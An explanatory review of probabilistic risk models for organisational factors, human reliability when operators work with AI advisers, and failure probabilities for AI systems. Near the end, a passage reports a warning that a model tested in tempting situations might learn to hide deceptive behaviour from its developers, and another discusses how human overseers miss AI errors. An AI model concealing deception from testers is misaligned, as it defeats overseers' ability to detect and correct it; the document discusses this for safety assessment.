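On one platform the BORA team tried four sources for the grades: a questionnaire that offshore workers had already filled in, technical safety audits, expert opinion, and accident investigations. The questionnaire answers changed the probabilities very little. There were too few investigations to use systematically. The audits were the most useful source, but an analyst still had to choose the relevant sentences from long reports and decide how relevant each one was.

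The expert meetings were quick and produced little disagreement, but only two or three people from operations took part, and they never gave a grade below D. After weighting, every basic event on the platform was rated average or better. This conflicted with the platform's records, which showed more leaks than average. Haugen and colleagues could not tell whether the experts were too optimistic or the platform really was in good condition. One platform's leak count may also be high by chance.

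The team had also hoped to publish default weights for companies that could not hold workshops, but it published none because it could not get access to enough installations for the case studies. Haugen and colleagues defend the method as a way of organising what people know before a decision, and value what the analysis teaches more than the numbers. That is a reasonable defence for using the method to choose between safety measures, but not for using it to compare a platform's total risk with a legal limit.

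### SoTeRiA: culture, money and aircraft maintenance

BORA grades "work practice" but does not model its causes. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi (2007) tried to add them in her doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland, *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis*. She argued that without principles grounded in theory and evidence, all models of organisations "look equally good, or equally poor". Ali Mosleh supervised the thesis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to cut aviation accidents by 80%, funded it.

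The result is Socio-Technical Risk Analysis (SoTeRiA), a framework that runs from the values of an organisation down to the fault tree:

- Safety culture, meaning the values that people in the organisation share.
- Structure and practices, such as training, staffing and rewards.
- Safety climate, meaning what staff believe the organisation actually expects of them, both across the organisation and within their own group.
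- The PSFs of the individuals who do the work.
- The work process of the unit, for example how a maintenance department inspects and repairs.
- The safety-critical tasks that the unit performs, and through them the event trees and fault trees.

Regulators, business conditions, politics and the physical environment act on these levels from outside. Separating culture from climate is useful because the two can differ. Managers may sincerely value safety and still pay bonuses for speed, and mechanics will judge what is expected of them from the bonuses. A questionnaire mostly measures climate, so a poor score does not show whether the values or the practices need to change.

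Quantifying the framework requires more than a Bayesian network, because the framework contains feedback loops and the arrows in a Bayesian network can never form a loop. For example, an airline that is short of money may cut training, and the resulting errors may cost it more money. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi modelled such loops with system dynamics, a simulation technique that tracks how quantities build up and decline over time.

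Suppose an airline's mechanics find 100 minor defects a month and repair 100, with 20 waiting. If the airline cuts overtime and repairs fall to 90 a month, the backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 140 after a year. If the chance of flying with a dangerous defect is proportional to the backlog, it has risen sevenfold, although it barely changed in the week of the cut. Going back to 100 repairs a month would leave the backlog at 140. A fixed multiplier for "poor maintenance management" cannot represent either the delay or the failure to recover.

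In the airline application, the system dynamics model simulates financial stress, safety culture and the condition of the mechanics. A Bayesian network uses these to estimate maintenance quality and the airworthiness of the aircraft, and event and fault trees then calculate accident risk from airworthiness. A later journal article, *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems*, set out this combination of techniques formally.

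SoTeRiA can therefore represent more than the models of the 1990s could, above all time and feedback. It also has many more links, and the model needs a value for the strength of each. The airline example was meant to show that the techniques could work together. It does not show that airlines the model rates as risky have more accidents, and without such evidence Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi's remark about earlier models also applies to hers.

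### Mining a plant's own records

Mohaghegh later set up a laboratory at the University of Illinois, where her group looked for the missing numbers in the many maintenance logs, investigations and problem reports that nuclear plants produce. *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors* (Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on one variable, the quality of a plant's training programme.

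They first built a causal diagram from academic articles, industry procedures and regulations. In the diagram, the design of the training programme affects the course content and the instructors' preparation. These affect the training materials and the instructors' performance, which affect how well the plant delivers the training. For each arrow, the analyst finds at least three references and rates each on three scales from 0 to 1: how credible the source is, how strong an influence it describes, and how well the analyst knows the subject. The strength of the arrow is the average of the strength ratings, weighted by the product of the other two ratings.

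One arrow runs from analysing a job to evaluating the knowledge and skills of trainees:

| Reference | Credibility | Strength | Analyst's confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Older international document | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Third reference | 0.945 | 0.995 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

The model uses the weighted average, 0.86, as the probability that the evaluation is good if the job analysis is good. The strength of 0.78 in the first row comes from a passage recommending that plants base entry requirements on a careful review of job descriptions. The analyst read this as "likely" and took the middle of the range that a standard scale gives for that word. The passage is only advice, and nobody had counted how often a good job analysis leads to a good evaluation.

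A formula like the noisy-OR in Phoenix then combines the arrows. The probability of poorly delivered training is 0.02 if both the training procedures and the instructors are good, 0.07 if only the instructors are poor, 0.13 if only the procedures are poor, and 0.50 if both are poor. For the whole diagram, the literature gives a probability of 0.0296 that training is poor.

Pence and colleagues then searched a year of one plant's records for the same variables. Staff at American nuclear plants log problems in a corrective action programme, and this plant's log held about 15,000 initial entries for the period. Software counted how often keywords from the diagram appeared, alone and together. These counts gave a probability of 0.00023, about 130 times lower than the figure from the literature. A Bayesian calculation that treated the two figures as independent and equally accurate estimates produced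 a distribution with a median of 0.0039.

The median is a compromise between two different quantities. The search measures the share of logged problems in which training comes up, not the share of training that is poor. If the staff became more conscientious and logged twice as many trivial faults, the measured probability of poor training would halve. Pence and colleagues recognised this bias and proposed a correction:

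P = (training problems logged ÷ all problems logged) × (all problems logged ÷ all tasks performed) × (real training problems ÷ training problems logged)

If staff performed a million tasks that year and logged only one in three of the problems that involved training, P would be 0.00023 × 0.015 × 3, or about 0.00001. Pence and colleagues did not know either number for the plant and left the correction to later research.

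Pence (2020), in *Theorizing and Quantifying Organizational and Social Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied a more advanced text search to the event reports that American plants file with the NRC and estimated the probability of poor training at 0.0000007, about 40,000 times lower than the figure from the literature. The low value is unsurprising because plants report only relatively serious events to the NRC, but a risk model needs a single value for a clearly defined quantity.

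The choice affects the HEP. In SPAR-H, low training multiplies the HEP for a diagnosis by 10, so if p is the probability that a crew is badly trained, the average multiplier is 1 + 9p. This is 1.27 with the figure from the literature and 1.002 with the one from the plant's log. Pence and colleagues had not yet linked their measure of training to SPAR-H's ratings. They planned to do so by setting thresholds, and warned that their figures were only a demonstration.

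Much else depended on judgement, including the diagram's structure and the line between good and poor. Training specialists at a nuclear plant checked the diagram's structure and contents, but not the probabilities. The simplified diagram also left out the time that trainees and simulators have available, cultural factors, and managers' attitudes to training, which are the things a company under financial pressure is most likely to change. The model covers them all with a single allowance for unknown causes, so it cannot estimate the effect of cutting simulator time.

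The ranking of causes may be more useful than the probability. In the version built from the literature, making the programme's design certain to be good would cut the probability of poor training by 27%. Doing the same for training procedures would cut it by 26%, for instructors' performance by 22%, and for the evaluation of trainees' skills by 2%. The inputs are too rough to separate the first two, but the first three have much larger effects than the fourth.

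### Common cause failure and the alpha factor

Bad maintenance does the most damage when it disables two machines that are supposed to back each other up. Risk analysts normally allow for this with a parameter that they estimate from past failures. For a pair of machines, such as a reactor's two emergency diesel generators, a common choice is the alpha factor:

α₂ = failure events that hit both machines ÷ all failure events

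Suppose each generator fails with probability Q, and Q₂ is the probability that one shared cause disables both. Single failures then have a combined probability of 2(Q − Q₂), so α₂ = Q₂ ÷ [2(Q − Q₂) + Q₂]. Solving for Q₂ gives

Q₂ = 2α₂Q ÷ (1 + α₂)

The industry figure for diesel generators that start but then stop running is α₂ = 0.0138, meaning that fewer than one failure event in 70 hits both machines. If Q is 0.01, the probability of such a shared failure, Q₂, is about 0.00027. Both generators can also fail independently, with a probability of about 0.00009, so the total probability of losing both is about 0.00037. This is almost four times the 0.0001 obtained by treating all failures as independent.

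The alpha factor is an industry average, so it already includes the typical effect of management, but it combines all plants and all causes. Joint failures are too rare for analysts to break the data down much further, and a new reactor design has no failure data.

### Simulating the repair of a diesel generator

Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tried to calculate an alpha factor from its causes. They work in Mohaghegh's laboratory, which also has a project on AI-driven maintenance. The US Department of Energy and Constellation, which runs nuclear plants, shared the cost of the diesel study.

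The team used event reports for 2013 to 2025 to pick one representative weakness, a brass coupling in the pipe that carries lubricating oil to the generator's turbocharger. Engine vibration slowly cracks the brass, and the cracking speeds up if a technician refits the coupling slightly out of line. When a crack goes through the wall, oil leaks out and the generator stops.

The simulation has two parts. One calculates when a crack starts and how fast it grows. The other uses an event tree to model whether the maintenance staff notice the crack, decide to repair it, and repair it properly. The size of the crack affects what the staff do, and a bad repair affects the next crack. The team estimated the probabilities of the staff's actions with IDHEAS-ECA and Bayesian statistics. Each run simulates both generators for 40 years in 12-hour steps, about 29,000 in all, and records at each step whether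 neither, one or both have failed. The simulation is run many times to account for chance and uncertainty in the inputs.

The resulting alpha factor had a mean of 0.0023, a sixth of the industry figure of 0.0138. Its distribution was roughly lognormal with a median of 0.0020, which implies a 90% range of about 0.0008 to 0.005, all well below the industry figure.

The coupling is a small part of a diesel generator, however. Of the 52 generator failures in the historical database, only one involved it. The team therefore took a weighted average of the simulated value and the industry value:

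α₂ = (1 × 0.0023 + 51 × 0.0138) ÷ 52 = 0.0136

This is 1.6% below the original. If the coupling represents a wider class of faults that caused three of the failures, the result is 0.0131, which is 4.8% below the original. In the example with Q at 0.01, the 1.6% reduction lowers the chance of losing both generators by about 1%. To halve the alpha factor, the team would have to simulate the causes of about 31 of the 52 failures and get equally low values for all of them.

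Even the 1.6% reduction is questionable, because 0.0138 is already an average over all causes, including the coupling. If couplings fail in pairs less often than average, other parts must do so slightly more often, and their figure would be 0.0140. Using 0.0140 in the formula instead of 0.0138 brings the total back to 0.0138. The reduction is real only if the simulated plant's couplings are better than those in the industry data, for example because its staff repair them more carefully. The omega factor addressed this double-counting problem in 1995.

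The more informative result came when the team varied all the inputs together and calculated how much of the spread in the alpha factor came from each. The probability of an imperfect repair contributed the most, far more than the properties of the metal. This shows that the repair probability is the input whose uncertainty matters most. It does not show that maintenance is the main driver of joint failures in this system, as Bui and colleagues conclude, because an important cause that engineers know precisely would add nothing to the spread. A plant that wants a better estimate should still spend its money on observing repairs before testing more brass.

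The study links human error to a physical failure more closely than BORA or SoTeRiA, which use experts' weights and ratings in place of the physics. It models the organisation in less detail, with no variables for budgets, staffing or managers, whose influence is implicit in the repair probability. To predict the effect of a maintenance cut, an analyst must first estimate how the cut changes that probability.

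### What a check against outcomes would take

Bui and colleagues acknowledge that data for directly validating such a simulation are generally unavailable, so they use a procedure called probabilistic validation instead. It combines several versions of the model with the uncertainty in the inputs, puts bounds on the alpha factor, and checks whether the bounds are acceptable for the decision. This is a sensible way to discourage overconfidence, but the bounds account only for the kinds of error the team thought of.

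A direct test would need far more coupling failures than the one in the historical record. If the true alpha factor for couplings were 0.0138, the chance of seeing no double failure in n coupling failures would be 0.9862ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 216. Testing the parts of the model separately is more realistic. Engineers can compare predicted cracks with cracks in couplings that plants have removed, and inspectors can count how often technicians misalign couplings when refitting them.

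BORA would be easier to test as a whole, because leaks happen much more often than double generator failures and Norwegian operators already report them to the regulator. Suppose that platforms with good grades average one leak a year and those with bad grades average 1.5. Researchers would need about 80 platform-years in each group, such as 16 platforms over five years, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The assessors would have to grade the platforms before the leaks happened, because knowing about a platform's leaks could lead them to grade it lower.

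## Human reliability when operators work with AI, 2018 to 2026

BORA and the diesel generator simulation deal with people who maintain machines. Other people have to supervise a machine that makes decisions and step in when it is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when engineers assume that people will do this reliably. The software followed a fixed rule and was not AI, but the crews, like operators of a faulty AI controller, had to notice that the automation was wrong and stop it in time.

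### The four-second pilot

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

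Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it at once and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to its motor. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed this assumption. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the guidance presumes that pilots respond to a runaway within four seconds.

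Assuming that pilots will respond correctly amounts to using a human error probability (HEP) of zero. A nuclear analyst without data would start from 0.5 or 1. Because Boeing made this assumption, it did not consider the hazard serious enough to need a second sensor. The FAA's general principle is that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, so Boeing would have found a single sensor hard to defend if it had assumed that pilots might not respond.

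Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a failed sensor. A failed sensor also triggers a stall warning that shakes the captain's control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the tests had none of these distractions.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Countered MCAS several times, then cut the motor's power on the advice of a third pilot who was travelling in the cockpit | Landed safely |
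| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018, same aircraft | Countered MCAS more than 20 times with the wheel switches | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Cut the power with the nose still trimmed down, and apparently restored it about half a minute before impact | 157 people died |

The captain of the first flight did not record in the maintenance log that he had cut the power, so the next crew did not know what had worked. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none matched Boeing's assumption. Three crews are a tiny sample, but if the HEP had been below 0.13, the chance of losing two or more of the three aircraft would have been under 5%. Any unreported encounter would lower that bound. But the Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA had expanded the procedure in response to the first crash.

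Some people at Boeing knew that the HEP was not zero. In 2012 two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator. One reacted in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Between 2015 and 2018 six internal documents repeated the ten-second finding, but the committee's staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so. The project's chief engineer approved MCAS without knowing about the ten-second finding, its reliance on a single sensor or its repeated activation.

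The committee's Democratic majority staff attributed these failures to pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, hold down costs and keep to the schedule. Boeing also got references to MCAS removed from the pilots' manuals. An international panel of aviation experts found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The panel also found, as quoted in The Peninsula, that the agency had very few human factors experts on its certification staff.

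A joint study by the FAA and industry concluded in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design, although the nuclear industry had been using THERP for almost 20 years. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, and recommended that the FAA develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots and then require manufacturers to use them. Al Douri and Jafarli have since applied cognitive HRA and a Bayesian network to the Ethiopian crash in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, but they still describe HRA for aviation as a research gap.

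### Four ways to fail with an AI system

An AI adviser or controller adds at least four human failure events to a risk model:

| Human failure event | When it can happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The AI is wrong | In 2003 Patriot missile crews fired on two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, and three people died |
| Rejecting right advice | The AI is right | An operator who has seen false alarms ignores a true one |
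| Not noticing that the AI has failed | The AI is wrong or silent | A reviewer treats the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong |
| Taking over too late | The AI is wrong and time is short | The ten-second test pilot |

The Patriot case comes from Stein (2026), *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on regulators who use AI to review safety documents. Stein attributes the crews' unwarranted trust to training that put too little emphasis on independently checking the system's classifications. The first and third events are the usual forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than one otherwise would.

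A measure that reduces one of these failures can increase another. Suppose an adviser is right 99 times in 100, and a warning about its mistakes leads operators to reject an additional 1 in 20 of its correct recommendations. Over 100 recommendations, the warning adds about five rejections of correct advice and prevents at most one acceptance of wrong advice. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how serious each mistake is, so the analyst needs separate probabilities for the two events.

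All four are failures in responding to something. AI can also add latent errors, for example when engineers use it to design equipment or plan maintenance and nobody notices a false assumption. Operators then have to deal with the result years later.

### Do the old methods still apply?

*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) describes three obstacles. First, HRA methods sort work into fixed task types and performance shaping factors (PSFs), none of which were meant for AI systems. Second, nobody can fully predict how a model with billions of parameters will affect its users. Third, if the model keeps learning, any analysis of it soon goes out of date.

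The second obstacle is that AI changes the operator's job. Skogstad and colleagues expect people in hazardous industries to stay in the loop for the time being, either taking part in each decision or handling the exceptions. They worry that operators will unintentionally drift out of the loop as they rely on the system more and understand it less. It is hard to assign a human error probability to an operator whose readiness to take over is gradually declining. Automation can also add work at a bad moment. The airline captain Chesley Sullenberger has described how a last-minute runway change requires resetting several systems, even though a skilled pilot could work out the new approach faster unaided.

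The third obstacle is indirect effects on training, staffing, status and culture. Sullenberger has also said that airline pilots used to rank just below astronauts in public esteem and now rank just above bus drivers. A less respected job might attract different people or leave operators less confident about overruling a machine, but no HRA method has a rating for these effects.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, is less worried about the methods. Bye works at Halden, where the 14 crews were tested, and thinks AI may not create any failure modes beyond those of ordinary automation. In his view, the person's role in relation to the technology is what matters, however it was built. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so analysts can still use them. Safety requirements also stay the same. Bye contrasts a model that is right 94% of the time with the failure rates of around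 one in a million required in nuclear process control.

Bye seems right about the categories. In IDHEAS-ECA, accepting wrong advice is a failure of understanding or decisionmaking, missing a malfunction is a failure of detection, and a late takeover belongs in the method's separate calculation for time. The plant can also remove part of the first obstacle by freezing the model, though Skogstad and colleagues point out that this gives up some of the model's capability.

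However, having the right categories does not give the right probabilities. Bye himself asks whether people who have only ever monitored will still be able to intervene, and whether their skills will decline. These concerns are much the same as the second and third obstacles. Language models probably also differ from older automation. A failed pump controller usually produces a strange reading somewhere, while a language model can express a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. If so, the failure mode still fits an existing category but is more likely to occur.

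### What an analyst can do today

An analyst may need to estimate the probability that a control room crew will accept an AI adviser's wrong diagnosis of an accident. SPAR-H has no factor for AI, but Skogstad and colleagues point out that several existing factors could cover it. The interface factor explicitly includes software. Other factors could apply if the adviser makes the task more complex or the crew lacks training with it. Petro-HRA's teamwork factor, or the work processes factor in SPAR-H, would fit if analysts came to see the AI as a colleague, which Skogstad and colleagues thought in 2024 sounded like science fiction.

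With everything else nominal, the choice of factor gives these results:

| Where the analyst puts the AI | Rating | Multiplier | HEP for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Missing or misleading | 50 | 0.5 |
| Interface | Poor | 10 | 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | 0.1 |
| Complexity | High | 5 | 0.05 |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | 0.02 |

The HEP for the same crew with the same wrong advice can therefore range from 0.02 to 0.5. The top row seems the best fit, but an AI adviser is awkward to rate on an interface scale. A badly labelled gauge is always bad, whereas an adviser may need a multiplier of 0.5 on the many days when it is right and 50 on the day when it is wrong, so the analyst has to treat right and wrong advice as separate situations, much as ATHEANA does with a faulty indicator.

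The multipliers mostly go back to THERP, and nobody measured them with an adviser that gives reasons. IDHEAS-ECA is newer, and its base human error probability of 0.3 for failing to understand a situation when key information is misleading may be more realistic, but it was not set for AI advice either. Skogstad and colleagues prefer new task types and factors for AI, or methods that simulate the operator's work as it unfolds.

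Late takeover is easier to calculate, because IDHEAS-ECA already treats time separately. Suppose pilots have ten seconds to stop a runaway stabiliser, and that their reaction times are lognormal with a median of four seconds and a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.5 (an illustrative figure). The probability of being too slow is

P_t = Φ(−ln(10 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.5) = Φ(−1.83) = 0.034

Even if four seconds is the correct median response time, about one in 30 pilots would respond too late. If simultaneous alarms raise the median to seven seconds, the probability of responding too late, P_t, rises to 0.24. Boeing could have measured the median in its own simulator with the alarms switched on.

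*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, describes an AI assistant for reactor control rooms that simulates the operator's workload and uses a language model with IDHEAS-ECA to estimate the operator's HEP as events unfold. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, the assistant restricts its own actions and asks for human approval. The researchers tested it on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. The design keeps people in charge, but it appears to ask for approval when it estimates that the operator is most likely to make a mistake. It also depends on base HEPs that researchers have not yet checked for operators who receive AI advice.

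### What experiments have measured

The best measurements come from medicine, and Stein collects several of them. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed patients from written cases, with or without an AI model's opinion. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations are often the first safeguard that designers propose, but when the biased model explained its reasoning, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the difference between the two biased versions was not statistically significant.

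The gain was 2.9 points and the loss was 11.3, so this adviser would do more harm than good only if over a fifth of its advice were biased. Any decent product gives biased advice less often than that, so the average effect of AI help is usually positive. In a more recent trial, help from GPT-4 raised physicians' accuracy in a chest pain scenario from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would probably help more.

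A risk model needs the probability that a person goes along with the AI when it is wrong. In several older studies of diagnostic software, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11% of cases after consulting it. That range can't be used directly as this human error probability because its denominator includes cases in which the software was right. If the software was wrong in a fifth of cases, and all the harmful changes occurred in those cases, a 6% rate overall would be a 30% rate when the advice was wrong. In another experiment, residents' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when they used a system that researchers had manipulated to give wrong interpretations.

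People's accounts of what they would do are poor evidence of how they will act. Some pilots told researchers that they would not shut down an engine on the basis of a false automated alert, but then did so in the simulator. Many HEPs come from expert judgement, and if the experts share the pilots' confidence, their estimates for automation bias will be too low.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. These losses occurred in decision tasks and when AI alone outperformed people. When people alone outperformed AI, the combination did better than either. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, cite the analysis as evidence that human overseers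 can fail to detect errors or intervene effectively.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the unfavourable case is now more common. But the result concerns average performance. An operator who makes a few good recommendations worse may still be worth having if they stop the rare one that would wreck the plant. Gaube and colleagues separate three goals for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. Only the third requires the combination to beat the AI on average. The 106 experiments provide little evidence on the first, which matters most for a reactor or an aircraft.

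There is hardly any evidence on how reliably nuclear operators work with AI. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers on trust in AI and automation and reported that nobody had yet studied the particular risks of nuclear plants in relation to trust in language models. One meta-analysis they cite found that people's trust in AI depends on its performance, its reputation and how human it seems. Changing an AI adviser's tone of voice could therefore change how much operators rely on it, even if its accuracy stayed the same. Because these findings are about trust rather than error rates, they don't give an analyst a human error probability.

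### Habit and the organisation

In most of these experiments, people use a system only briefly. Stein argues that the larger problem is organisational and develops over months or years. When a tool is usually right, checking it seems like wasted effort, and people who stop checking lose the skill. Managers see work going faster and have no reason to object.

More accurate AI can make this worse, because reviewers encounter errors less often. A reviewer who checks 20 findings a week from a tool that is 95% accurate encounters about one error a week. With a tool that is 99.9% accurate, that falls to about one every 50 weeks, and almost every check finds nothing.

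Adding reviewers may not help. Stein cites experiments from 2000 in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member expected somebody else to look. People who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds, but having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. Accountability is one of the few organisational factors in this subject with experimental evidence, although a laboratory can create a sense of it more easily than a company can.

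Stein therefore proposes that a qualified person form a view on the most important findings before seeing the AI's. Under his proposals, staff would also do some reviews without AI to keep up their skills, each judgement would have a named owner, and every AI finding would link to its evidence. He also suggests planting errors in the AI's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. Bye has a similar idea, which he calls wild, for a control room adviser that mixes good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert.

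Analysts lack an estimate of the human error probability (HEP) when the AI is wrong. They could get one directly by planting errors in the AI's output and measuring the share that reviewers miss. Repeating the test would also show whether habit is lowering the catch rate. An organisation would need to plant about 200 errors in each of the two periods being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. This is feasible in document review, but control room tests would have to be run in a simulator, where operators expect trouble.

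The evidence for gradual decline is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. Stein acknowledges that AI-assisted nuclear review is too new to have an operating record, and most of the experiments he cites involve decisions made in seconds or minutes. Regulators have some advantages over pilots, including time, several layers of review and a duty to write down their reasons. Stein notes that the NRC's human factors guidance covers automation at the plants it regulates, and he would like the agency to apply the same discipline to its own use of AI.

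### What the law assumes about overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, which Gaube and colleagues describe as a way to deal with risks that remain after technical safeguards. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how many errors they may miss. Awareness is weak protection, because automation bias persists even when users know that the system is imperfect, according to a review that Stein cites.

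The legal duty therefore resembles the FAA's guidance before the MAX crashes. Both rely on a person noticing the problem and acting in time, and neither requires anyone to measure how often that happens. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a PRA also measures. Bye asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight.

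For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a watch list, the Act also requires two people to verify a match separately. Suppose each of them accepts a false match one time in ten. If they err independently, both accept it one time in 100. This rises to one in 44 with moderate dependence on THERP's scale, and one in 18 with high dependence. Two verifiers who see the same image and the same confidence score from the same system are unlikely to err independently, even in separate rooms.

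## Failure probabilities for AI systems, 2023 to 2026

A second check of a face match matters only when the system has made a false match, so a risk model that includes the checkers must also include how often the AI is wrong. An AI failure probability is the probability that an AI system gives a wrong or harmful output on a defined demand, under stated conditions of use. It has the same form as the probability that a pump fails to start, but it is much harder to estimate.

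### What the figure has to specify

For a control-room AI adviser that diagnoses upsets, the demand should be one request for a diagnosis after an upset. If the analyst counts every question the operators ask, hundreds of easy ones about procedures will hide a poor record on diagnosis. The conditions of use include the model version, the instructions and plant data it receives, and whether the instruments supplying the data are working. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a failure. A correct diagnosis that arrives after the crew has run out of time is a failure in a PRA. A refusal to answer may be one too, but it needs its own probability, because a crew without advice behaves differently from a crew with wrong advice.

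Requests to an AI system vary far more than demands on a pump, so a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University gave the example of Cruise, which expanded its driverless cars to San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses. Cummings also called the maintenance of AI systems a major and often overlooked risk. Maintenance makes failure rates harder to estimate too. Analysts can estimate a pump's failure rate from decades of data on similar pumps, but a developer may replace an AI model every few months, and the old version's record is weak evidence about the new one.

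Two copies of a model that receive the same data will often make the same mistake, because they share the same faults. By comparison, fewer than one failure event in 70 among paired diesel generators affects both machines. If each copy of a model is wrong 1% of the time, and 60% of those errors come from a shared weakness, both are wrong about 0.6% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 0.01% of the time.

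An AI's wrong answer can also look exactly like a right one. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by MIRI, which opposes building superintelligent AI, a former ExxonMobil engineer applies the industrial distinction between evident failures, such as a flat tyre, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Developers can test a model in situations that tempt it to deceive them, and if it does, the failure is evident. The engineer warns that training the model to pass such tests may also train it to hide the behaviour, which a pump cannot learn to do.

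### Three million trials

Tests of AI systems are subject to the same statistical limit that made 14 failure-free simulator runs nearly useless. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, so ruling out a failure probability of p or higher takes about 3/p failure-free trials.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
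|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 49 | 78 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The top and bottom rows correspond to the two figures that Bye contrasted, a model that is right 94% of the time and the one-in-a-million failure probability required for reactor control. The two failure rates differ by a factor of 60,000, and a model that was right 99.9% of the time would still fail 1,000 times as often as the target allows. A system that just met the target would have a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing the same test, it would need a failure probability about 13 times lower than the target.

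One advantage of AI systems over human crews is that developers can test them many more times. Nobody can put a crew through three million accidents, but a developer running a thousand copies of a model at once could finish that many one-minute trials in about two days.

Three million representative trials are hard to find. Suppose engineers write 3,000 different accident scenarios and a program rewords each one 1,000 times. If the model's success depends on the accident and not on the wording, this amounts to 3,000 trials, and a test with no failures supports a bound of only 0.001. The test may also omit some kinds of accident. If one real accident in 10,000 is of a kind that the model misdiagnoses half the time, the model's failure probability is at least 0.00005, or 50 times the target, but a test without that kind of accident would not reveal the problem.

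The test also needs a reliable way to mark the answers. A marking program that misses half the errors doubles the upper bound on the failure probability. One that wrongly rejects one right answer in 10,000 reports about 300 false failures, which people then have to check. An AI model similar to the one being tested may miss the errors that model makes.

Bye would get round this by confining the AI to a narrow job. He describes a machine-learning controller that kept a chemical plant's tank at the right level where a conventional controller could not be used. If such a controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for exactly that job. Bye thinks they can treat this kind of software much like any other, since they can largely check that the same input gives the same output, but he thinks nobody can fully trust a language model. Engineers can also put a conventional safety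 system behind the AI. If that system fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the AI, the AI's failure probability need only be as low as 0.001, and 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that.

### Scoring a general-purpose model in bands

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, has no single demand on which to test it. Some of the worst outcomes also involve no malfunction, because the AI works very well for someone who wants to cause harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines risk modelling as laying out, step by step, the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. A test score for a model's hacking skill is an input to such a calculation, and most published estimates give only inputs of this kind.

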